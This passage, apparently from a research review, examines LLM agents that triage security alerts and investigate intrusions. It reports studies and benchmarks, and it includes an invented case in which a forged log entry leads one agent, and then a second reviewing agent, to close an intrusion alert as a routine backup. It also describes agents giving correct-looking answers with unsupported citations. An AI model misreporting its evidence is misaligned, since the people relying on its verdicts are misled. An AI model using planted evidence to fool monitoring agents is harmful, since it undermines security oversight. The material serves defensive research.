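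Such a rule might still be worthwhile, because a dismissal ends the investigation while an escalation hands it to a person. These agents made roughly equal numbers of tool calls before either decision, with a ratio between 0.86 and 1.25, though we might expect them to look harder before a dismissal. Four of the five approaches had found less before a dismissal. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

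### Decisions changed under review

Self-Refine and CoVe both reviewed their decisions with their earlier reasoning still visible. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions and CoVe changed 157, mostly for the worse, so models do not always defend their first answer.

| Approach | Wrong decisions repaired | Right decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 of 117 (14%) | 79 of 1,130 (7%) |
| CoVe | 25 of 120 (21%) | 132 of 1,127 (12%) |

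The study reports how many decisions the reviews repaired and how many they broke, and the total numbers of right and wrong decisions can be worked out from its scores before review. The reviews had some ability to spot errors, because a wrong decision was about twice as likely to change as a right one. But right decisions outnumbered wrong ones by more than nine to one, so the reviews would have had to change wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate of right ones to repair as many as they broke.

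Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 73 of them from dismissal to escalation. False alarms rose from 8 to 65, yet the number of attacks caught fell from 116 to 110. In 74 of the 95 cases the model had retrieved no new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted what was already in its context.

CoVe changed 79 escalations to dismissals and 78 dismissals to escalations. The attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67, and its false alarms rose from 16 to 69. At least 63 of the 79 alerts it newly dismissed were attacks it had already caught. This looks like the overreaction to disagreement that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma, with the model's own checking questions taking the place of the adviser. An agent that holds on to its first answer too firmly would not reverse so many of its answers.

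### Three explanations for the dismissals

An agent that dismisses an attack after finding nothing may have committed early to a harmless explanation and then interpreted everything else to fit it. It may also have started with a reasonable or exaggerated expectation that alerts are harmless, and seen nothing to change it. Or it may have been unsure and treated the absence of records as evidence that the activity was harmless. All three explanations predict the dismissals that Tsegai and colleagues found. They recorded every search and the final decision, but not what the agent believed at each step.

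Researchers could distinguish these explanations by pausing the agent after it reads the alert and again after each search, and asking it how likely an attack is. They should ask in a copy of the conversation so that the answer doesn't influence later steps. An agent that expects harmless alerts would start with a low probability and stay there. One that treats absence as evidence would start higher and drop with each empty result. An agent committed to an early hypothesis could show either pattern, so researchers would also need to change the run itself.

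To test whether the agent commits to its first hypothesis, researchers could replace its first thought with "this looks like a scan" in some runs and "this looks routine" in others, while keeping the search results the same. If it does, its decision will follow the planted thought even when later records contradict that thought. They could test the effect of the agent's expectations by telling it that half of the alerts in the queue are real attacks.

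A test of whether triage agents treat an empty search result as evidence would vary only the reply to the search. One version would return no results, and the other would add a note that the searched logs don't cover the machine in the alert. An agent that weighs empty results properly should be less inclined to dismiss the alert after the second reply.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran an experiment with ordinary factual questions. They removed the passages that answered each question from a search index and varied what the search tool returned. On one set of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know in 25% of cases when the tool returned an empty list, and in 34% when the tool explained that the index might lack the information. The share rose to 70% when the tool also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". The search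 had found nothing in all three versions, so the wording of the reply affected the model's conclusion.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) removes selected facts from an agent's tool results and, in one version, provides another tool that returns them on request. That version separates agents that never look for the missing evidence from those that get it and still act wrongly.

One existing result counts somewhat against early commitment. Tsegai and colleagues tested the investigating agent from their later system, AIDA, on its own. They told the agent that finding nothing is not evidence that an alert is harmless and that missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. On a subset of 300 alerts, it caught 50 of 54 attacks with five false alarms, even though it still wrote and reread its own hypotheses and nobody reviewed its decisions. But these instructions may have changed its first hypothesis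 as well as its reading of empty results. The researchers also told it that for scans the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack, which is a strong hint on this benchmark.

### How far the results reach

All of the figures on the five approaches come from one attack scenario, and 223 of its 225 attack alerts concern reconnaissance, in which an attacker looks for weaknesses. Of these, 126 came from guessing the names of web pages and folders, 94 from scanning a WordPress site and three from scanning services. The other two came from gaining higher privileges, so the figures provide almost no evidence of how agents handle the later stages of an intrusion.

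Two detection rules, both triggered when a web server rejects a request as malformed, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from these two rules would have caught those 220 without a false alarm, far more than any of the five approaches caught. The benchmark thus mostly tests whether a model recognises a rejected request as part of a scan. In many networks, faulty software also sends such requests, and an analyst might reasonably close a single alert about one.

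The choice of search matters a great deal for such alerts. A scanner that guesses folder names requests each name once, so a search for the flagged name finds only the original alert, while a search for the sender's address finds all the scanner's requests. Tsegai and colleagues describe a missed attack of this kind in a second scenario. The agents in the main study had few chances to recover from a poor first search, because Direct-Prompt could make only three tool calls and a ReAct run only five.

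Other data of this kind is scarce. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) found only one existing alert dataset that met its requirements, and ALERT-BENCH takes its labelling method from that dataset.

Triage agents sometimes lean towards escalation instead of dismissal. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo et al., 2026) tested an agent built at Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents. The agent missed 14 of 475 attacks (3%) but escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts (27%). Attacks made up 60% of the cases, compared with 18% in ALERT-BENCH, and the agent and its tools were also different, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the direction of the error.

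The model may also matter. Tsegai and colleagues tested the five approaches only on GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave models an alert together with the network recording behind it. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-5 dismissed 2 of 50 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dismissed none. The older and smaller GPT-4o-mini dismissed 7, but it also escalated 18 of 50 harmless alerts, which does not suggest a general bias toward calling alerts harmless. However, these models were given the evidence, so the test leaves out the step at which GPT-4.1 most often went wrong.

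Stronger models may also search better after a failure. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how much agents changed their queries from one search to the next in a collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed them almost four times as much as GPT-4.1 Nano, a smaller relative of the model in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-4.1 Nano often gave up without an answer. However, *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that read one page of results about a gene, found no direct match and concluded that no evidence existed.

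In the experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues, the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, said they didn't know in only 3% of cases when told explicitly that the search had found nothing reliable, compared with 1% when the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. They mostly answered from memory, and in 39% of cases the answer was right. A model has no memory of who logged in to a particular company's server last night, so a triage agent with the same habit would be relying on what is usually true of similar alerts.

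## An intrusion investigation over many tool calls

The case below and its numbers are invented. It combines mechanisms that researchers have mostly observed separately. An agent investigates an unusual *scheduled task* (a program that the operating system starts at set times) on a company's file server.

An intruder has stolen the password of svc-backup, the account that the company's backup software uses. The intruder uses it to log in to the file server and create a task that archives the finance department's folder every night and sends the archive out of the network. To hide this, the intruder adds a false line to the server's application log, where programs record what they are doing: "Backup job 4471 registered." The line contains no instruction to the model, unlike *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants a command in the data for a model to obey. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues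 (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that current defences look for such commands and miss plain false claims.

A detection rule raises an alert about the new task. Four in five past alerts of this kind were harmless, so the odds start at 4:1 in favour of a backup job, the only harmless explanation considered here. The table lists the result of each tool call, the likelihood ratio a careful analyst would assign to it, and the updated odds.

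| Call | What the agent finds | Fair ratio, backup to intruder | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task's settings: it archives the finance folder at 2 a.m. | 1:1 | 4:1 |
| 2 | The server's application log: "Backup job 4471 registered" (forged) | 3:1 | 12:1 |
| 3 | The same log, searched for "4471": six progress entries (forged) | 1:1 | 12:1 |
| 4 | File activity: the task read 38 GB | 1:1 | 12:1 |
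| 5 | Logins: svc-backup came in from an employee's workstation | 1:12 | 1:1 |
| 6 | The firewall log, searched for the server's name: no records | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 7 | The IT handbook: every file server has a nightly backup | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 8 | A second agent searches the application log for "4471": seven entries | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 9 | The second agent checks permissions: svc-backup may read the finance folder | 1:1 | 1:1 |

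After the first call, the agent writes that this looks like a backup job. That is reasonable at 4:1 odds, but the remark is now in its context, and the agent next looks for signs of a backup.

The agent finds the forged line. Suppose that 90% of real backup jobs leave a line like this, and that 30% of intruders who disguise a task as a backup forge one. The likelihood ratio is then 3:1 in favor of a real backup. But the agent doesn't consider forgery. If it assumes that only 1% of intruders would leave such a line, it gets a ratio of 90:1 and odds of 360:1. Its arithmetic is correct, but the 1% is too low because an intruder can write the line too. The agent writes "Confirmed: backup job 4471", and its later steps follow that hypothesis.

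Treating the third call's six new entries as independent evidence is double counting. One program wrote all seven entries, so anyone who forged the first would have forged the rest. An agent that multiplied its odds by 3 for each new entry would go from 12:1 to 8,748:1. The fourth call is a one-sided search, because the agent notes that the large volume of data read is consistent with a backup but not that it is also consistent with theft.

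The fifth call returns contrary evidence, a login from an employee's workstation. Suppose that 5% of real jobs begin with such a login, compared with 60% of intrusions. The fair odds that the job is real drop to even, so the agent's commitment is now premature. The agent keeps its hypothesis and writes that an administrator must have set up the job from their own desk, without checking whose workstation it was. Agents in 19 of the 95 failed runs described earlier likewise acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on.

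In the sixth call, the agent searches the firewall's records for a server name. This firewall records numerical addresses, not server names, so the search would have come back empty no matter what the task had sent. The agent sees the empty result and writes "No outside transfers."

The context is now full, so the surrounding program replaces it with a summary. After the seventh call, the agent passes the summary to a second agent to check. That agent finds the forged entries again, reports that it has independently confirmed the backup job, and closes the alert, although a fair count of the evidence gives an even chance that an intruder is copying the finance folder.

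### Searches that separate the hypotheses and searches that don't

Seven of the nine searches would have returned the same result whoever had created the task. Each of those results has a likelihood ratio of 1:1, so together they don't change the odds, and seventy more like them wouldn't either. The agent's record still looks thorough because it contains nine searches and an explanation for one oddity.

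Real ratios are rarely exactly 1. If the seven results were independent and each had favoured a backup by 1.1:1, together they would have moved the odds of a backup from 1:1 to about 2:1, which still leaves about a one-in-three chance of an intruder.

The agent could separate the hypotheses by checking the backup server, which keeps its own list of jobs and which the intruder cannot reach. Job 4471 is not on that list. Suppose that 2% of real jobs are missing from it, because someone has only just created them, while a forged job is always missing. The job's absence is then 50 times as likely if the job is forged, which raises even odds to a 98% chance of an intruder. If the agent had checked the list straight after the second call, when the fair odds were 12:1 against an intruder, this result would have raised the chance of an intruder from about 8% to 81%.

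If the same search had listed job 4471 with the right folder and start time, the agent would have had good reason to treat the task as legitimate and close the alert. The job number alone would not have been enough, since an intruder can copy the number of a real job.

The value of this search depends on the list being complete and the intruder being unable to write to it. If there is a 20% chance that the intruder also controls the backup server and would add a false job there, a missing job is still strong evidence of an attack (1:40), but a listed job becomes much weaker evidence of a backup (about 5:1).

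A good search also can't fully correct earlier miscounting. An agent that had reached odds of 360:1 in favor of a backup by ruling out forgery, and had explained away the workstation login, would drop only to about 7:1 after finding the job missing. It would still be 88% confident that the task was a backup.

### How the summary outlives the log

Before the compression, the agent's context contained the log line with its time and the name of the log it came from. Anyone who reread it could notice that the entry was in a log on the suspected server and appeared minutes after the new task. The summary reads: "The task is backup job 4471, confirmed in the logs. An administrator set it up from a workstation. No outside transfers." It omits the source of the entry and states two unreliable claims as fact. The administrator's role was a guess, and the claim about outside transfers came from the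 faulty firewall search.

The second agent inherits the error because it starts from the first agent's conclusions. The summary also includes a job number, and searching for it leads the agent back to the forged entries. The choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues measured need not be involved, since the second agent has no earlier answer of its own to defend.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built a workflow with this kind of handoff in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. One model call chooses searches, mostly from a short menu, and a program runs them. A second call summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict from the summary without seeing any log lines. It can also send the case back for one more round.

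They tested it on two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server, one during an attack and one outside it, with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small models each ran 100 times on each stretch. On the attack logs, they gave the right verdict in 81% to 100% of runs and called the attack benign in only 7 of 400. The same models never recognised the attack when they had only the alert and an overview of the data. (The paper's text says that they all called it benign, but its table shows that three of the four mostly answered "uncertain".)

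So a model can detect an obvious attack from a summary of the logs. This attack included 286 failed logins for one user, and the instructions named repeated login failures as the first thing to look for. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test a verdict based on the raw logs, so we can't tell what the summaries lost. In one printed example, the summary gave the source of the failed logins as 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Those logins could have come from a faulty program on the server or from a web page passing on an outsider's guesses. The model giving the verdict correctly called it an attack, with a confidence of 0.9, but it had no log lines it could use to rule out the faulty program.

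The second round also made little difference for GPT-5-mini, the most cautious model. On the harmless logs, it requested more evidence in 98 of 100 runs and still ended with "uncertain" in all 100. Its instructions allowed "benign" only with high confidence, and the extra searches covered the same logs as the first searches.

Jajodia and colleagues built an agent for SIABench, their benchmark of security investigations. In this agent, a model summarises every tool output before the agent reads it, and the prompt for that summary includes the agent's latest thought. In the constructed case, the summarising model would read "this looks like a backup job" before it read the log. The model summarises long outputs in pieces and carries its summary of the earlier pieces into each later one, so its summary of the first piece can affect the rest.

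The summaries helped overall. Without them, GPT-4o exceeded its context limit in 11 of 25 scenarios and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7, while neither did with them. GPT-5 accepts much longer inputs and never exceeded its limit, but it still answered more questions correctly with summaries when the logs were large (88% against 82% on network recordings, and 76% against 65% on copies of a computer's memory). On smaller files it did about as well without them. These tests assume that the evidence is intact. If nobody has forged any records, an agent loses little when a summary omits a record's source.

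### Two benchmarks of longer investigations

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* from the logs of a fictional company's cloud systems, where they re-enacted eight real attacks. The logs fill 57 tables. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a fact that usually lies several records away, such as an account's identifier. The agent has up to 25 steps, and at each step it either queries the database or submits its answer. It has to work out for itself how the tables are organised.

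A right answer scores 1. A wrong answer that contains the last intermediate finding on the reference route scores 0.4, and one that contains only the finding before it scores 0.16. The average score is therefore at least as high as the share of right answers.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1 (high reasoning) | 0.582 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
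| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

The newest models in the test date from November 2025, so current ones may do considerably better. Wu and colleagues varied the step limit for some models, and scores rose steeply between 5 and 15 steps and levelled off between 15 and 25. This fits the constructed case, where the later searches added nothing, but an agent could also stall because it can't write a working query. Across models, the share of queries that worked correlated with the score at 0.86.

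Wu and colleagues also changed which tables GPT-4o could search. It scored 0.260 with all the tables, 0.213 without the alert tables, and 0.459 with only the alert tables. Part of the gain from searching only the alerts is because they generated the questions from the alerts. But the gain also suggests that GPT-4o got lost in the ordinary logs, where the agent in the constructed case does most of its searching.

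Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark covers more kinds of evidence, with 229 questions about network recordings, memory copies, malicious files and logs, spread over 25 investigations. The agent answers the questions one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 11 models, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each investigation, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 81% and got every question right in 5.

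If errors were independent, a model that answers 82% of questions correctly would complete about 4 of 25 investigations without a mistake, since each has about nine questions. Sonnet completed twice as many, so its errors cluster in some investigations. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of this. Another part is what the researchers call question dependency, where one missed answer leads to errors in later answers that rely on it. They list it as the leading cause of failure for 7 of the 11 models, including the two best. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from a network recording can't answer any later question about that PDF. The early error spreads because the agent lacks the file, even if it isn't defending an earlier belief.

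A cause closer to premature commitment is "shallow investigation", in which a model relies on obvious keywords and doesn't explore other lines of analysis. When asked who was scanning the network, for instance, weaker models named the address that had sent the most traffic, while stronger ones looked for the pattern of a scan. Shallow investigation is among the top three causes for six of the older models, but the researchers don't list it for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

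The newer models also fail in a different way. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly, while GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and answered 15% wrongly. GPT-5 fails less often, but a larger share of its failures reach the analyst as definite answers.

These investigations can't measure how often an agent sticks with a harmless explanation. The questions in ExCyTIn-Bench state that a security incident has occurred, and all 25 of Jajodia and colleagues' investigations concern real attacks, so the agent has to find out what the attacker did. In the constructed case, it has to find out whether there is an attacker. SIABench's separate set of 135 alerts does test that, because 80 are harmless, and it counts how often a model dismisses a real attack. But it scores only the verdict, so it doesn't show whether a model that dismissed an attack had settled on a harmless explanation early.

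### Right answers that the evidence doesn't support

Both benchmarks score answers, and an agent can reach a right answer without the evidence for it. Wu and colleagues print a run in which GPT-4o had to identify the account behind a suspicious rule in someone's inbox. Over 16 steps it followed a user from a login to an email, then to an alert about a malicious link. It submitted the account identifier (SID) attached to that alert because it "appears multiple times, indicating it is the relevant SID". The answer was correct, but none of the queries they print returned a record of the inbox rule, and the repeated rows came from one alert, so they count as one piece of evidence. The agent in the constructed case reasons the same way about its seven log entries.

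Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured unsupported findings directly in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They took 64 actions, such as a payment to an account number that appears in a bill, from saved runs of an agent in a simulated bank. The agent had cited its sources by short codes such as "in-3", which a separate table linked to records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna read the saved records and had to identify which of the records containing the account number the agent had cited.

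In 28 of the 64 cases, establishing this requires the table of codes. The researchers gave the models the records once without the table and once with it.

| Model | Table of codes | Said the evidence was insufficient, correctly | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
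| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet named a source in 26 of 28 cases, and 22 of those guesses were right. A test that checked only the answers would have counted all 22 as correct. In most of these cases, the obvious guess was the right one. An intruder who forges a log entry is trying to make the obvious guess wrong, so guessing this way should be right less often in a real intrusion.

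The two models also made the same unsupported but correct claim in 11 of the cases. They agreed because they made the same guess, much as the second agent in the constructed case gave an "independent" confirmation because both agents relied on the same forgery.

A summary that reads "confirmed in the logs" has lost the same kind of link that Yun and colleagues removed. An agent that continues from it has to say that it doesn't know which log, search again or supply the missing link itself, and these results suggest that it will often do the last. The study is limited evidence for this because the researchers removed the table deliberately and did not measure how often real systems lose such links. Both models had reasoning switched off and answered each version once, and the records came from a simulated bank. Even with the table, each model got 15 of the 64 cases wrong.

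### Which steps of the case rest on other tasks

None of these security studies varies when a false clue appears in an investigation, and none counts how often an agent abandons a false lead. The study of 500 cloud faults comes closest. It counts the failed runs in which agents kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it, but not how often agents adopted a wrong hypothesis and then dropped it. The evidence for most steps of the constructed case therefore comes from different tasks.

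| Step in the case | Closest evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trusts its own early remark (call 1) | Gemma grew more confident in an answer it could see | Factual questions with two options |
| It believes the forged line (call 2) | None | |
| It counts repeated entries as confirmation (calls 3 and 8) | One printed run by GPT-4o | A security investigation |
| It explains away the workstation login (call 5) | 19 of 95 failed runs | Mostly questions that need web searches |
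| It reads an empty search as reassurance (call 6) | Dismissals after empty results in ALERT-BENCH | Security alerts, nearly all about scans |
| It fills in a source that the summary has lost | Sonnet's 26 unsupported claims | Records from a simulated bank |

The second row matters most because the other errors build on the forged line. Breitinger and colleagues write that no existing benchmark measures whether an attack planted in the evidence carries through to a forensic conclusion. They also cite a contrary result, in which the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models did not change significantly when researchers added comments claiming that the code had already been audited. Those models could check the claim against the code they were given, whereas the agent in the constructed case would first have to decide to query the backup server.

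## Ways to make an agent revise its hypothesis

The second agent in the constructed case reviewed the first agent's conclusion, but it failed because it started from the same summary and went back to the same forged log entries. To make agents revise their hypotheses, developers have tried intervening after the agent reaches a conclusion, intervening while it is still searching, changing how it records its hypotheses, and changing its training.

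### Reviewing in a new session

The simplest remedy is to open a new session, paste in the finished work without the conversation that produced it, and ask the same model to find the errors. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

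Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of reported problems that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors the review found) and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
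| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| New session | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| New session | Only the work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but its 1.5-point lead over a single ordinary self-review could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, but that claim came from the first run, where the new session scored 37.2%. In the next two runs it scored 25.0% and 23.7%.

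The result also depends on Song's decision to exclude one run of the ordinary self-review. Song excluded it because 92% of its problem descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be the model's own output. With that run included, all three differences would be significant. The model also reviewed in Korean in the old session and in English in the new ones. The scoring program compared its findings with Korean descriptions, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

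Even the best condition missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors. Song also used the method on the paper itself. One new session found 15 errors in the draft. A later one found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or wrong author names, which the earlier reviewer had missed. The first published version still credited Tsui's paper with two percentages that do not appear there. A new session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell whether a cited source contains the figures attributed to it.

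### A thesis, a challenger and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues built a more elaborate reviewer, AIDA, for alert triage. They designed it after finding that agents which reviewed their own decisions in the same context broke more right verdicts than they repaired. AIDA gives a language model three roles and works in rounds:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and adds each result to a ledger, where it can't be overwritten. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
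2. When the Strategist has enough evidence, or has used its five searches, it must state a *thesis*: attack or harmless, with the ledger entries that support it.
3. The Adversary receives the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that a record contradicts the thesis or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
4. The Judge reads both sides and either gives a verdict or orders another round, naming the evidence to fetch. After three rounds it has to decide.

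The Judge's instructions require concrete evidence of malicious activity before it escalates an alert. Before dismissing one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify the dismissal. An empty search alone should not be enough to dismiss an alert.

In one case, the Strategist was 95% confident that seven logins to a mailbox within three minutes were an attack, because no person logs in that often. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the company's network, and that mail programs reconnect this way. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

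AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958 on the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH. The best of the five simpler approaches, Direct-Prompt, reached 0.744. The counts below follow from the published rates and the number of verdicts the Judge changed. The last row shows the two-rule shortcut described earlier, which needs no model.

| Method | Attacks caught (of 225) | Attacks missed | False alarms (of 1,022) | Alerts sent to analysts |
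|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 134 | 40.4% | 1 | 10.8% |
| AIDA's Strategist, before review | 218 | 3.1% | 43 | 20.9% |
| AIDA, final verdict | 218 | 3.1% | 12 | 18.4% |
| Escalate every alert from two detection rules | 220 | 2.2% | 0 | 17.6% |

AIDA sends analysts more alerts than any of the simpler approaches, but this is a minor drawback. Attacks made up 18.0% of the alerts, so a perfect system would have sent analysts 18.0% of them.

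The Strategist had already caught 218 attacks before anyone challenged it, and the review caught none of the seven it had missed, so the review did not cause the fall in missed attacks. The Judge changed 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It overturned no correct verdicts, which is much better than the same-context reviews did.

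The instructions described earlier, on empty searches and on scans, probably explain much of that. The Strategist also chose better searches. It got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with at least 97 for each simpler approach. It still wrongly dismissed four of those ten attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues then removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks.

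| Who decides | Attacks caught (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Adversary, after reading the thesis | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Judge, without a challenge | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Judge, after a challenge | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Only the difference between the second and fourth rows is statistically significant. An agent whose job is to find fault raises too many alarms when it also makes the decision. Adding the Adversary raises F1 by 0.006, which could be chance, and uses more than twice the tokens. None of these versions shows the reviewers the Strategist's reasoning, so we can't tell from this experiment how much withholding it helped.

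On the full set of alerts, the Judge's decisions also closely followed the Adversary's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how strong its own challenges were. The Adversary rated its challenges at most 0.2 for every thesis the Judge upheld and at least 0.8 for every thesis the Judge overturned. A rule that overturned any thesis with a challenge rated above 0.5 would have produced the same 1,247 verdicts.

### How far AIDA's result carries over

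Tsegai and colleagues based AIDA's design on failures from the same 1,247 alerts they tested it on. They adjusted its prompts on 170 other alerts, but those came from the same simulated attack. A design fitted to one attack will look better on that attack than on others. On these alerts, the two-rule shortcut slightly outperforms the whole system.

They also ran AIDA unchanged on a second simulated attack, which included stolen data and cracked passwords. It caught 19 of 20 attacks among 337 alerts and raised two false alarms. This result is the better evidence that the design generalises, though the test comes from the same family of simulations as the first and contains few attacks.

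In a real queue, attacks would be much rarer. AIDA raised 12 false alarms on 1,022 harmless alerts, a rate of about 1.2%. If a company had 10,000 alerts a day and ten of them were attacks, AIDA would raise about 117 false alarms at that rate. At its average cost of $0.109 per alert, triage would cost about $1,090 a day, compared with $160 for Direct-Prompt.

Separating the roles does not make up for a model that performs them badly. AIDA with Qwen3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, matched its GPT-4.1 results on the 300 alerts. But F1 fell to 0.656 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and to 0.098 with the 8-billion version.

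Neither the Adversary nor the Judge can search for more evidence. In the second simulated attack, the one missed alert concerned a web address that a scanner had requested only once. The Strategist searched for that address, found only the original alert and proposed dismissing it. The Adversary and the Judge read the same limited evidence and agreed. They would also have had difficulty with the forged log entry in the constructed case, because the ledger would accurately record the forgery.

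The Judge can order more searches to handle such cases. The Adversary could object that nobody had checked the backup server, and the Judge could then send the Strategist to check it. With GPT-4.1, all 1,247 investigations ended in the first round, so the Judge never ordered more searches.

### Checking what the search has left out

Lu and colleagues intervene earlier, while the agent is still choosing its searches. Their prototype, DiagGuard, adds two defences to an existing agent that diagnoses faults in cloud software. Neither defence is given the correct answer. Before the first query, the *Grounder* gives the agent a profile of what the data store contains, so that it sees kinds of evidence it might otherwise overlook. The *Verifier* adds a list of checks at the start that agents often skip or get wrong. When the agent drafts an answer, the Verifier tells it to reconcile that answer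 with all the evidence it has gathered.

They derived the checks from failures on one benchmark and tested them on two others, which avoids the main weakness of AIDA's evaluation. Accuracy at naming the faulty service rose in all 14 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both came from a set of only 57 incidents. The smallest was two more incidents solved, and the largest was an increase from 2 to 22. ThinkDepth.ai, whose failed runs Lu and colleagues had coded by hand, gained 6.5 points with one model and 9.0 with another on a larger set of 400 incidents.

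They measured each defence separately on those 400 incidents, with ThinkDepth.ai, a model called Doubao and five runs per incident.

| Set-up | Correct, on average | Correct in at least one of five runs | Rounds with a search | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.5% | 62.3% | 14.1 | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 65.8% | 19.2 | $0.17 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 67.3% | 16.3 | $0.10 |
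| Both | 52.5% | 73.0% | 18.7 | $0.16 |

The Grounder is more cost-effective, adding 4.5 points for about one cent. The gain from using both defences is roughly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they fix different failures. In the disk-fault incident described earlier, the agent had fixed on a noisy advertising service. With both defences, it went on to examine the machines the services ran on and found the faulty disk.

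The gap between the first two columns shows how much the agent's success depends on chance. Without any defence, the agent got 62.3% of incidents right at least once in five attempts, so for many incidents it could reach the right answer but usually didn't. The defences raised the figures in both columns by about 10 points, so the gap stayed about the same.

DiagGuard improved the agent's search for evidence more than its interpretation of that evidence. On the 57 incidents, the share of runs that claimed a fault had spread between two services without checking the calls between them fell from 57.3% to 44.7%. The share that abandoned a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1% to 4.7%. But the share that misunderstood what a measurement meant did not change significantly (11.8% to 13.6%). Mistaking a forged log entry for a genuine one is a similar error, and a longer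 list of searches may only give the agent more records to misread.

### When it helps to state a conclusion

AIDA requires its Strategist to commit to a thesis, but early commitment did harm in other experiments. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 said "No" and then invented factors. In conversations where the user revealed the task in pieces, models that offered a full answer early scored lower. Mehta and Datta advised against using their own instruction to choose a strategy and stick to it.

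Timing accounts for some of the difference. The Strategist states its thesis after its searches, whereas GPT-4 gave its answer before any reasoning.

A more important difference is who tests the claim. Gemma trusted an answer too much when it could see that the answer was its own, and gave way to critics too easily when it couldn't. Both tendencies are a problem when the agent that wrote the thesis also has to defend or abandon it. In AIDA, the Adversary reads the thesis as someone else's claim, and Tsui's models corrected far more errors under that condition. The Judge has no earlier answer of its own to defend. A written thesis helps both by giving them a definite claim and a list of records to check it against. Mehta and Datta's instruction had the opposite effect because it told the agent not to examine its strategy.

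The remaining difference is whether an agent can fetch new evidence. Self-Refine mostly reversed its decisions without any. DiagGuard's Verifier also works inside the agent's own context, which should have made things worse, judging by the triage results. But the agent could still search after each prompt from the Verifier, and it ran about five more rounds per incident. This suggests that a same-context check can help if it leads the agent to search the data again.

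AIDA provides little evidence on this point because GPT-4.1 never used a second round. GPT-OSS 120B did so more often, and the later rounds corrected seven of its theses and made none worse. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), they corrected 18 and made 33 worse. Fetching more evidence seems to help a model that can interpret it.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

All the remedies so far let the agent settle on one explanation and then test it. Another group of systems records several explanations, or at least what the agent does not yet know, so that later evidence can still change the balance. In theory, this record should be a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state of the world s given everything the agent has seen, h:

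b(s) = P(s | h)

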